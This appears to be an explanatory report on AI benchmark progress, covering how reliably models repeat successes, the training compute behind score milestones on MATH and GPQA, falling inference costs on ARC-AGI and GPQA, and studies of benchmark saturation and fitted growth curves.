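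Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 private problems of FrontierMath's Tier 4, once by hand on the ChatGPT website and once through its usual harness. The model solved six problems in each run, four of them both times, for a total of eight different problems. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved, the two runs would have shared fewer than one solved problem on average. Success in one run was therefore a fairly good sign of success in the other.

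Epoch AI got a similar result in a larger experiment, running GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1 to 3. The share of problems solved at least once was 29% after one run, 35% after two, 39% after four and 46% after 32. Each doubling of the runs added fewer problems than the one before. The first two figures imply that, in a second run, GPT-5 would again solve about 80% of the problems it solved in the first.

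Epoch AI also chose ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each. It solved none. The later audit found errors in about 43% of the benchmark's problems, roughly as many as the 125 that no model had solved, so most of the ten were probably impossible to answer correctly. The failures are therefore weaker evidence of a limit on GPT-5's ability than they seemed at the time. Of the problems with a reachable answer, GPT-5 solved between 72% and 81% (134 problems) at least once, but only about half in a single run.

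Models also tend to succeed on the same problems. Epoch AI sorted all its runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 problems solved in any run were solved in at least two groups. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, was the exception. It solved 14 problems that no other group did, so a different tool expanded the set of solved problems more than repetition did.

The table compares five other experiments, together with GPT-5's first four tries, against what independent attempts at the same average score would produce.

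| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Solved at least once | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with SWE-agent, SWE-bench Lite | 17.9% | 6 | 32.7% | 69% |
| GPT-5, FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 | 29% | 4 | 39% | 75% |
| DeepSWE-Preview, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 5 | 52.9% | 88% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 5 | 76.2% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 4 | 68.7% | 96% |
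| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 4 | 99.2% | 99.98% |

OpenAI reported that Sol solved 68.7% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, within four attempts. Sol failed 44% of the tasks on the first attempt and solved fewer than a third of those in the next three. If it had had the same 56% chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four, so most of its failures were concentrated in particular tasks.

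Astra, by contrast, solved more than nine in ten of the tasks it first failed (12% of the total) within the next three attempts. Suppose that each model always solves some of the tasks and has a single lower chance of solving each of the rest. The two SRE-Bench figures would then imply that Sol always solved about half the tasks and solved the other half about one time in ten, while Astra always solved about 70% and solved the remaining 30% about six times in ten. Other divisions would also fit the figures, but in any of them Astra could solve nearly every task, though it was unreliable on many.

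### Why the same model succeeds once and fails the next time

Small differences between runs have many chances to grow over a long task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The experiment had 60,000 runs in total, and the models included Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-Preview, a coding model unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark.

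In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens. Their wording then differed slightly, and one run searched a single file while the other searched a whole folder. The run that searched the single file put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program, while the other found the right place and solved the task.

Runs still diverged when the temperature was set to zero to remove randomness, because small differences in how computers round numbers remain. The scores varied about as much as before. With one harness, the change also lowered DeepSWE-Preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%, so some randomness can help a model find a solution. Across all configurations, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a record that beats the last one by two points in a single run may be luck.

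Repeated runs of one model can get similar scores while solving noticeably different sets of tasks. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent with GPT-4 six times on SWE-bench Lite, and each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks. Across the six runs, the system solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once.

The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki analysed eleven attempts at a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem he had written. Solving it takes seven steps, each with its own idea. Only one attempt reached the right answer, although the eleven together covered most of the steps.

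Epoch AI uses a rough formula for such problems. If a solution needs *k* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, it solves the problem with probability *p* to the power *k*. With seven steps, one success in eleven means getting each step right about 71% of the time. A 50% success rate takes about 91% per step, and a 90% success rate takes 98.5%. To go from one success in eleven to 90%, the model therefore has to cut its errors per step about twentyfold, from 29% to 1.5%. Steps are rarely equally hard or independent, but the formula shows why a first success can come long before dependable success.

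### Whether 90% on average means dependable success

A model with an average score of 90% will, on average, solve between 59% and 90% of the tasks five times in a row. The share is 59% if the model has a 90% chance on every task, and 90% if it always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always solves the rest.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured where real models fall between such limits. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% and solved 49.1% of the tasks in all five attempts, between limits of 10% and 63.5%. DeepSWE-Preview averaged 34.4% and solved 15.5% in all five, between limits of about 0.5% and 34.4%. A model averaging 90% would solve 73% to 82% of the tasks every time if it fell at similar points between its own limits. The simple model of Astra's SRE-Bench results gives 73% at an average of 88%. So a model that averages 90% probably solves about three quarters of the tasks, or slightly more,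 every time.

Rewording a question is a tougher test than repeating it. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues tested nine models with downloadable weights on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They asked each question in 24 versions that differed in phrasing, number of worked examples, added noise such as random characters, and temperature. A model passed on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24.

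On IMDB, where models judge whether a film review is positive, the models scored between 95% and 97% and gave consistent answers on 81% to 94% of the questions. If they had failed at the same rate but at random, they would have been consistent on 33% to 54%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, the models averaged 92%. Two of OpenAI's open models had almost the same BoolQ score, but one was consistent on 78% of the questions and the other on only 56%.

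Across all the datasets, the average score accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models become robust once they master a task, so researchers need not pursue robustness separately. The evidence for the overall trend is strong, although a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also counts as consistent. The BoolQ results also show that an average score just over 90% can be a poor guide to consistency, and this is the range where users most need to know how consistent a model is.

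Results look less reassuring for agents, which work through many steps with tools. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They ran each model five times on 165 research and web tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools well but were more sensitive to rewording.

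Some of that flat trend comes from how consistency is measured. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the share *p* of successful runs and compute (2*p* − 1)². Out of five runs, a model scores 1 if it succeeds or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. A model that always fails therefore gets a perfect consistency score, which can fall as the model starts to succeed. The measure helps judge whether a user can predict an agent's behaviour, but it can make early gains in success rate look like a loss of reliability.

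The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy would also be consistent, but argue that agents are still far from perfect accuracy. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found high consistency only where scores were already close to 100%, and did not test tool use or commercial models. Together, the studies suggest that models begin to succeed reliably late in the rise toward saturation, and later on long tasks than on short questions.

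### How much later dependable success comes

First successes quickly become routine when new models keep arriving. By October 2025, models had together solved nine of the 48 Tier 4 problems at least once, and in November Gemini 3 Pro solved nine in a single run. The combined total reached 17 in January 2026, and in March GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 in one run. The combined total was 20 by then, and Google's AI co-mathematician solved 23 in May. Each time, the best single run matched or passed the previous combined total within one or two months.

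The problems behind these counts were not necessarily the same, but the overlap was large. GPT-5.2 Pro's record run in January solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved. Repeated runs of the weaker version of a model also indicated how well the stronger version could do in one run. Epoch AI found that ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of Tier 4, the same share as one run of GPT-5.4 Pro.

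Models take longer to solve 90% of tasks on every try than to reach a 90% average. If they fall between the limits, as Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-Preview did, they need an average of 95% to 97% to solve 90% of the tasks five times in a row. On SWE-bench Verified, the frontier score rose from 93.9% in April 2026 to 97.0% in July. On ARC-AGI-2, it passed 90% in July 2026 and reached 95.0% in September. Progress on GPQA was slower, with corrected scores of 91% in December 2025 and 95% in September 2026. On MATH, o1 passed 90% and reached about 95% in a single jump.

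Models therefore probably became reliable on most tasks between zero and nine months after scores reached 90%, and two or three months is typical for the recent coding and puzzle tests. This estimate is based on repeated runs of two coding models well below the frontier, and it applies to identical tasks under identical conditions. The delay is probably longer for agents that must handle reworded requests.

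## Training compute and running cost along the way

Record scores rose partly because developers used more compute for training, but the increase in compute was smaller than the score records suggest. On MATH, the first model to pass 90% probably used between 4 and 20 times as much training compute as the first to pass 10%. On GPQA the factor was probably between 1 and 20, and outsiders cannot narrow that range much further. With the training methods of 2023, the same gains would have taken at least 30 times as much compute, and possibly thousands of times as much.

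Running costs followed a different course from training compute. The first high score on a test can be extremely expensive, but a year later a similar score may cost a hundredth as much or less.

### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that its totals cover pre-training, the first long run on text, including the compute behind any older model the developer built on. The totals exclude experiments, failed runs and later fine-tuning, which Epoch AI records separately. Training GPT-3, which scored 5.2% on MATH, took on the order of 10^23 operations.

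If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on, its training compute can be estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from the result takes about four more. Google trained PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, on about 780 billion tokens, so its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Minerva is PaLM with some extra training on mathematics, so its total is only slightly higher.

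The second method estimates compute from the chips used and how long they ran. OpenAI trained its largest ImageGPT model for about 2,500 chip-days on chips that can perform 125 trillion operations per second. Large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50% of that peak speed. At 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 operations. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute this way, at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, but had to rely on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run.

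When even those details are missing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's scores. When Epoch tested this method on several models by hiding their true figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

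Epoch AI uses GPQA as one of the benchmarks in this last method, so an estimate based on a model's GPQA score can't show how much compute that score needed. Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any analysis of how benchmark scores relate to compute.

### Training compute at the crossings of MATH and GPQA

The table gives the best available figure for the first model past each mark.

| Mark | MATH | GPQA (corrected for guessing) |
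|---|---|---|
| 10% | Minerva: 2.5 × 10^24 | GPT-4: 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 50% | Minerva with voting: 2.5 × 10^24; GPT-4 in one attempt: 2.1 × 10^25 | o1-preview: no estimate, but probably 1 to 5 × 10^25 |
| 90% | o1: no estimate, but probably 1 to 5 × 10^25 | GPT-5.2 Pro: no estimate |

The training compute range for o1 and o1-preview is an estimate for GPT-4o. Epoch AI considers it likely that OpenAI built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and in an analysis of OpenAI's spending it put GPT-4o between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The range does not include the reinforcement learning that turned the base model into o1, which was still a small share of total training compute at that time.

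On MATH, training compute therefore rose by a factor of between 4 and 20 as scores went from 10% to 90%. Most of that increase came before GPT-4. o1, which solved 94.8% of the problems, used somewhere between half and about 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4, which solved 52.9%.

These ranges may still be too narrow. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" estimate, a label that allows an error of up to 31 times in either direction. That would put GPT-4's compute anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes every other model in this section. The true error is probably much smaller, since a model of GPT-4's ability trained with only twice GPT-3's compute would have been an outlier in 2023. But a twofold difference between GPT-4 and o1 is well within the error of either estimate.

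OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-5.2 Pro, the last model for GPQA. The nearest evidence is for GPT-5, which Epoch AI thinks used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times as much as GPT-4, but it also groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3, which used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A reasonable guess is that GPT-5.2 Pro used a few times as much compute as GPT-4, though 20 times as much is possible.

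Training compute and benchmark scores are only loosely related, as Grok 4 and GPT-5 show. If about 8% of GPQA's questions are faulty, Grok 4 was the first model to pass the 90% mark, in July 2025. It also had the largest training run known to Epoch AI as of July 2026, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 24 times GPT-4's. GPT-5 passed the same mark a month later with a score two points lower. If the figure of 6.4 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 used less than an eighth of Grok 4's compute.

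### Where the estimates stop

Epoch AI has no training compute figures for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It uses curves to infer training compute from benchmark scores, and this method would overstate the compute used to train reasoning models, which also score higher because they compute for longer while answering. Epoch AI says that o3, like most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

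Each whole-numbered GPT generation before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times the compute of the last, but GPT-5 did not. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the reinforcement learning and other training that follows the first long run, and applied it to a smaller model. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Most of that growth is not included when only the final training run is counted.

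The one useful developer statement for 2026 is from Anthropic. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying that its frontier models were mostly trained with no more than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning, and "in many cases" considerably less. A reply notes that this claim covers most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so the larger Mythos and Fable models could have used more.

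If the claim holds for Claude Opus 4.8, it also allows a rough estimate for SWE-bench. SWE-agent first passed 10% on that benchmark with GPT-4 Turbo, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Opus 4.8, which solved 88.6% of SWE-bench Verified, would have used at most about 4.5 times as much. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to pass 90%, is one of the models that may have used more than that limit.

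No public compute estimate of similar quality exists for GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. Epoch AI's latest work on the subject, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates how much compute five leading developers have and how they divide it between research, training and serving customers, but not how much went into any one model. The compute ratio is therefore unknown for FrontierMath's Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, the two tests whose scores have recently risen fastest.

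### Why small increases in compute went with large gains

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold per year. They first measured how much capability grows with compute alone, using three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained at several sizes with one recipe. They then attributed any gain by newer frontier models beyond what compute alone would predict to better algorithms or data.

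The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on the slope. The first two LLaMA generations give fivefold and fourfold reductions a year, but the third gives a 20-fold reduction, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the third figure but found no good reason to drop it. They also assume that added compute gives the same gain at every scale, which they could not test.

Their capability scores suit this question better than the raw ratios. GPT-4 scores 1.60, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65, and ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 if the method stays the same. With the same method, going from GPT-4 to o1, which raised the MATH score from 53% to 95%, would therefore have taken about 57 times GPT-4's compute, and reaching GPT-5 would have taken about 500 times. Using the slopes of the individual LLaMA generations instead gives 30 to 290 times for o1 and 190 to 6,300 times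 for GPT-5. Both models probably used at most a few times as much compute as GPT-4.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated, for each level of pre-training compute, the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. They collected results for about 7,000 models, most of them fine-tuned versions of models with downloadable weights. At 10^24 operations, the estimated score was 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 42% on GPQA.

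GPT-4 had used about 20 times as much compute. Its June 2023 version solved 23% of the hardest MATH problems and scored 39% on GPQA. The evaluators were different and the best 2% are a favourable selection, but the gap on MATH is so large that most of it must be real.

On MATH the limit kept rising, so a model with a given compute budget could score higher in 2025 than in mid-2024, while on GPQA it was stable from mid-2024 to March 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe GPQA as knowledge-intensive, which suggests that new training recipes helped with reasoning sooner than with facts. They also warn that a new kind of recipe could lift the limit suddenly. Reasoning training seems to have done this on GPQA, where OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 50.6% and o1, probably built on a similar base model, scored 77.3%.

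Some of the apparent savings are compute that developers used elsewhere. A large model can generate training data for a small one, and the small model's total then leaves out the compute used for the large model. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded models that learned directly from larger ones, but developers rarely disclose how much of their training data came from another model.

Reinforcement learning brought the biggest single saving. Before September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and reach the same performance. In its illustrative example, developers could match a model like GPT-4.5, with about $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, using $20 million of pre-training and the same $2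 million of post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough, and it varies by benchmark.

From GPT-3 to GPT-4o, training compute rose roughly a hundredfold and the score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0% to about 5%. The o3 preview then scored 75.7%, although the released o3 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

Much of that gain came with a higher cost per answer, because reasoning training teaches a model to make good use of longer thinking. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison of two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a mathematics contest, 100 times as much thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 16 in the first case and 4 in the second, so matching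 the gain from thinking would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds the comparison interesting but weakly supported, since OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes and the charts have few points. Developers have probably also learned to do reinforcement learning more efficiently since then.

According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the gains from longer thinking level off, as in ARC Prize's tests, but newer models can use more tokens before that happens. Training and thinking time therefore work together, and the compute behind a score includes both.

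### What one ARC-AGI task cost

Running costs are easier to check than training compute, because ARC Prize publishes them with its scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs of the o3 preview on 100 hidden tasks. In the cheaper run, o3 made six attempts at each task, scored 75.7% and cost $26 per task. In the other, it made 1,024 attempts, scored 87.5% and cost $4,560 per task.

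The dollar figures are partly hypothetical because OpenAI never sold the preview. ARC Prize has twice changed the price it assumes, and now uses the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro. At that price, the expensive run's 5.7 billion tokens would cost $456,000 for the 100 tasks. Paying a person costs about $5 per task.

A year later, in December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5%. OpenAI said this cost roughly $12 per task, about 390 times less than the o3 preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*.

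The factor of 390 is so large in large part because the first run was wasteful. Most of the $4,560 went to raising the score from 75.7% to 87.5%, which multiplied the cost by about 170. GPT-5.2 Pro cost a bit less than half as much as the cheaper o3 run and failed on 9.5% of the tasks instead of 24.3%. A buyer in December 2024 who was content with 75.7% therefore saw a much smaller price drop than one who needed 87.5%.

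On ARC-AGI-2, higher scores also cost more per task. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed Nvidia's contest entry at 24% for $0.20 per task, Gemini 3 Pro at 31% for $0.81 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20. Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 54% at about $30 per task, increasing the odds of success 2.6-fold and the cost almost 40-fold.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize reports the total cost of running the hidden set of 55 games. GPT-6 Astra's best run with the standard harness scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. With OpenAI's own memory features, the model scored 99.9% for $18,817, or about $342 per game. Human testers received about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they finished, so Astra's near-perfect run cost roughly 20 times as much per game as a person.

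Astra's standard runs cost less with more reasoning. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% and the run cost $49,791, nearly twice as much as the run at maximum effort, which scored 62.7%. This is probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves, and each move adds the cost of processing the game's history again.

### How fast the price of a fixed score falls

Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given score falls by taking a model's score on a benchmark and finding the cheapest model that did at least as well at each later date. Across six benchmarks, the price per token of matching a score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. For GPT-4's score on GPQA, it fell by a factor of 40 per year.

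The price per token of a model scoring at least 50% on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 125 in 13 months, or about 80 per year. GPT-4 Turbo reached a raw score of 50% in November 2023 at $15 per million tokens. In December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model with downloadable weights, scored 53% at $0.12 per million tokens. If each of the 198 questions takes 2,000 tokens, the full test would have cost about $6 with GPT-4 Turbo and 5 cents with Phi 4.

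The same data give the lag between a frontier score and a cheap model that matches it.

| Score to match | First model and price per million tokens | Cheap model and price | Lag | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 50% | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023, $15.00 | Phi 4, $0.12 | 13 months | 125 |
| GPQA Diamond, 56% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024, $6.00 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, $0.18 | 8 months | 33 |
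| MATH (500 problems), 74% | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023, $15.00 | GPT-4o mini, $0.26 | 8 months | 58 |
| MATH level 5, 48% | GPT-4o, May 2024, $7.50 | Phi 4, $0.12 | 7 months | 63 |

These rates probably overstate how fast the price of real work fell. Epoch AI later wrote that the price study leaves out reasoning models, which produce far more tokens per answer, and that it is unusually vulnerable to contamination and to developers training for the tests. The steepest drops were the most recent, so prices may not keep falling that fast.

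Epoch AI now estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. For example, to score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini (April 2025) needed 43 million output tokens, while GPT-5.2 (December 2025) needed about 5 million at low effort. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to a factor of 5 over a full year. The o4-mini run averaged almost 150,000 tokens per problem, more than Epoch AI's old limit of 100,000, so Epoch AI must have run it later, with the higher limit.

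Token price alone can make a model look more or less expensive to run than it is, because models use different numbers of tokens per task. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But on coding tasks Astra used only a third as many, so at maximum effort the two models cost about the same per task. On Artificial Analysis' broader index, Astra also used fewer tokens, but not few enough to offset the higher price.

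The price of reaching a fixed score falls quickly, but new record scores often cost more than the old ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined price data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI and found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. On a chart of record scores, the cost of achieving each record therefore tends to rise over time.

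### Three dates for one benchmark

Models first succeed on a benchmark, succeed at the frontier and succeed at low cost on different dates. All three dates are known for SWE-bench Verified, if first success means a score of 10% and the other two mean a score of 90%.

| | Date | System |
|---|---|---|
| First success (10%) | By April 2024 | SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo |
| Frontier success (90%) | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview |
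| Cheap success (90%) | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3 |

The first step took two years and the second took three months. Luna is OpenAI's budget model, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Kaliaperumal calculated Luna's score of 92.9% from Vals AI's results for each difficulty group. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, scored 93.4%. GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's flagship in April at five times Luna's price, solved 82.6% in the same harness.

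High scores became cheap before the benchmark was fully saturated. The leading models still ranged from 93% to 97% in July, and their scores converged only by September. The lag between the first high score and a cheap one was even shorter for ordinary customers, who could not buy Mythos Preview. The first model above 90% that they could buy, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, came out a month or less before Luna.

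Cheap models tend to catch up unevenly, so the lag was longer on other tests. Kaliaperumal compared Luna with GPT-5.5 on 23 benchmarks, and Luna scored higher on 9. It did best on agent and professional work. It trailed on GPQA, FrontierMath and, most of all, recalling details from very long texts, where it scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. Kimi K3 scored 39.0% on the repaired Tier 4 of FrontierMath, between GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026. On the hardest mathematics, the best open model of July 2026 was therefore three to nine months behind OpenAI's models.

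## What studies of many benchmarks show about the speed of the climb

MATH, GPQA, SWE-bench Verified and the first two ARC-AGI tests have long score records partly because models eventually mastered them. Tests that researchers stopped using, or on which scores stalled, get less attention, so climbs of one to three years may not be typical. Several studies pool many benchmarks to measure how often scores saturate and how fast they rise. These studies also have selection problems, because they include only tests with enough reported scores.

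### How many tests saturate

The largest survey predates the current general-purpose models. Ott and colleagues gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a public repository. They could classify only 654 benchmarks, about one in six, because the rest had fewer than five record scores or covered less than a year. Some benchmarks have several measures, so the 654 gave 1,079 curves. Of these, 460 rose steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed nearly flat until a sudden burst, as on ARC-AGI-1.

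A flat curve can mean that models had reached the test's ceiling, that progress had stalled or that researchers had lost interest. Ott and colleagues scaled each curve from its first result to its last, so a test stuck at 40% can look the same as one that saturated at 98%. Many curves flattened early, but the survey can't show how many of those tests models had mastered.

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation more directly, on 60 text benchmarks in current use. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the gap that chance could produce:

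R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie, 0.37 when the gap equals one standard error, and close to 0 when the gap is several times larger. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.7 or more high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the noise. To stop very large tests from dominating, they use the square root of the number of questions as the sample size, so the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond count as 14. In OpenAI's results table of September 2026, the best score on that test is 96.0% and the fifth-best is 93.7%. These scores give an index of 0.93 (very high) with a sample size of 14, but only 0.34 (moderate) with 198. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed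 in the same category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, so the index is better for ranking tests than for counting the saturated ones.

The index can also be high when scores are not. On the coding test DeepSWE, the top five models in OpenAI's table score between 69.9% and 74.1%, so each leaves more than a quarter of the tasks unsolved. With that spread, the index would be above 0.7 for any test with fewer than about 6,600 tasks. For comparison, the original SWE-bench has 2,294.

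Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tests that saturate may therefore tend to do so early. But many leaderboards omit new models, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, so an old test may look unsaturated only because nobody has run the latest models on it.

Most of the usual safeguards made no measurable difference. Tests with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so the comparison could have detected only a very large effect. Tests with free-form answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English ones, but they were 16 months newer on average.

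Tests with more questions were less saturated. This is partly because more questions shrink the standard error, which lowers the saturation index for the same gap between models. Tests curated by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example, but models have since saturated ARC-AGI-1, so good design seems to delay saturation without preventing it.

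Deveci and Ataman count 25 benchmarks, out of 52, on which no OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model had reached 80% by August 2025. Of these, 15 came out in 2025, eight came out in 2024, and the other two were older tests of video understanding. These counts don't fully support their conclusion that models had passed nearly all tests released before 2025. At most 37 of the 52 tests date from before 2025, and models had not passed ten of those, which is more than a quarter.

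### Curves fitted to the records

A fitted curve could forecast when a test will saturate, but the records of scores are short. Krakauer fitted a straight line, a logistic curve (a symmetrical S) and a Gompertz curve (an S that approaches its ceiling more slowly than it left its floor) to the frontier scores on each of five tests. He chose between them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which favours a close fit and few parameters. Lower values are better, and differences under about 2 mean little.

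| Test | Points | Best curve | Fitted ceiling | AIC difference between the line and the better S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions from many school and university subjects) | 7 | Logistic | 94% | 1.1 in favour of the S-curve |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 10 | Straight line | – | 0.8 in favour of the line |
| MATH | 9 | Straight line | – | 7.5 in favour of the line |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 10 | Gompertz | 104% | 2.3 in favour of the S-curve |
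| GPQA Diamond | 8 | Logistic | 92% | 12.9 in favour of the S-curve |

The answer is clear only for MATH, where scores follow a straight line, and GPQA, where they follow an S-curve. The straight line cannot hold for long, since it would soon pass 100%. The S-curve has the strongest support of the five, but its ceiling of 92% is already wrong, since GPT-6 Astra has scored 96.0%.

The fitted ceiling for MMLU looks better. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, which makes scores much above 93% nearly impossible. GPT-4 had already scored 86.4% in 2023, so this fit included several points near the ceiling. An S-curve can locate a ceiling once scores have flattened, but a forecast is no longer needed at that stage.

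The same problem affects fits to broader measures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, and fits an exponential to these estimates. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to the same data, which implies that growth will level off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. The S-curve fits more closely, but it also has more parameters, so the closer fit doesn't show which forecast is right.

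Kaliaperumal fitted a straight line to the log-odds of success on SWE-bench Verified, using 14 scores from October 2024 to July 2026. The odds grew 5.8-fold a year, and the line accounted for 78% of the variation. The first and last scores alone give a faster pace of 7.5-fold a year. The score rose from 49% to 97%, which raised the odds from 0.96 to 32, a factor of about 34 in 21 months.

The two figures differ because the check uses only the best score at the end, from Claude Opus 5, while the fitted line also has to pass near the scores of other models released that summer, such as Kimi K3 at 93.4%. The check's 7.5 therefore describes the frontier, and the fitted line's 5.8 describes a typical leading model. A line through just the nine scores Kaliaperumal prints gives about sixfold growth, close to his result.

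Neither figure means that the pace was steady. By the developers' own scores, the odds rose only 1.6-fold in the six months to November 2025. Kaliaperumal also mixed developers' scores with independent ones, which differ by several points for some models, and he describes the 5.8 as an indication of scale, not a stable law.

The figures also don't predict how models will do on other coding tests. Another 5.8-fold rise in the odds would take a model from 97% to 99.5%, but that wouldn't show how it would do on DeepSWE, where the same model scores 73.7%. The growth in odds may not carry over to everyday programming either. Kaliaperumal cites a METR review in which software project maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, and the rejected share grew with newer models.

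### One scale for models and tests

Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index to follow progress for longer than any one test lasts. The index puts models and tests on the same line. Each model gets one number, its capability *C*. Each test gets two: its difficulty *D*, which is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and a slope *a*, which is high when the tasks are all about equally hard. The expected score is

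score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

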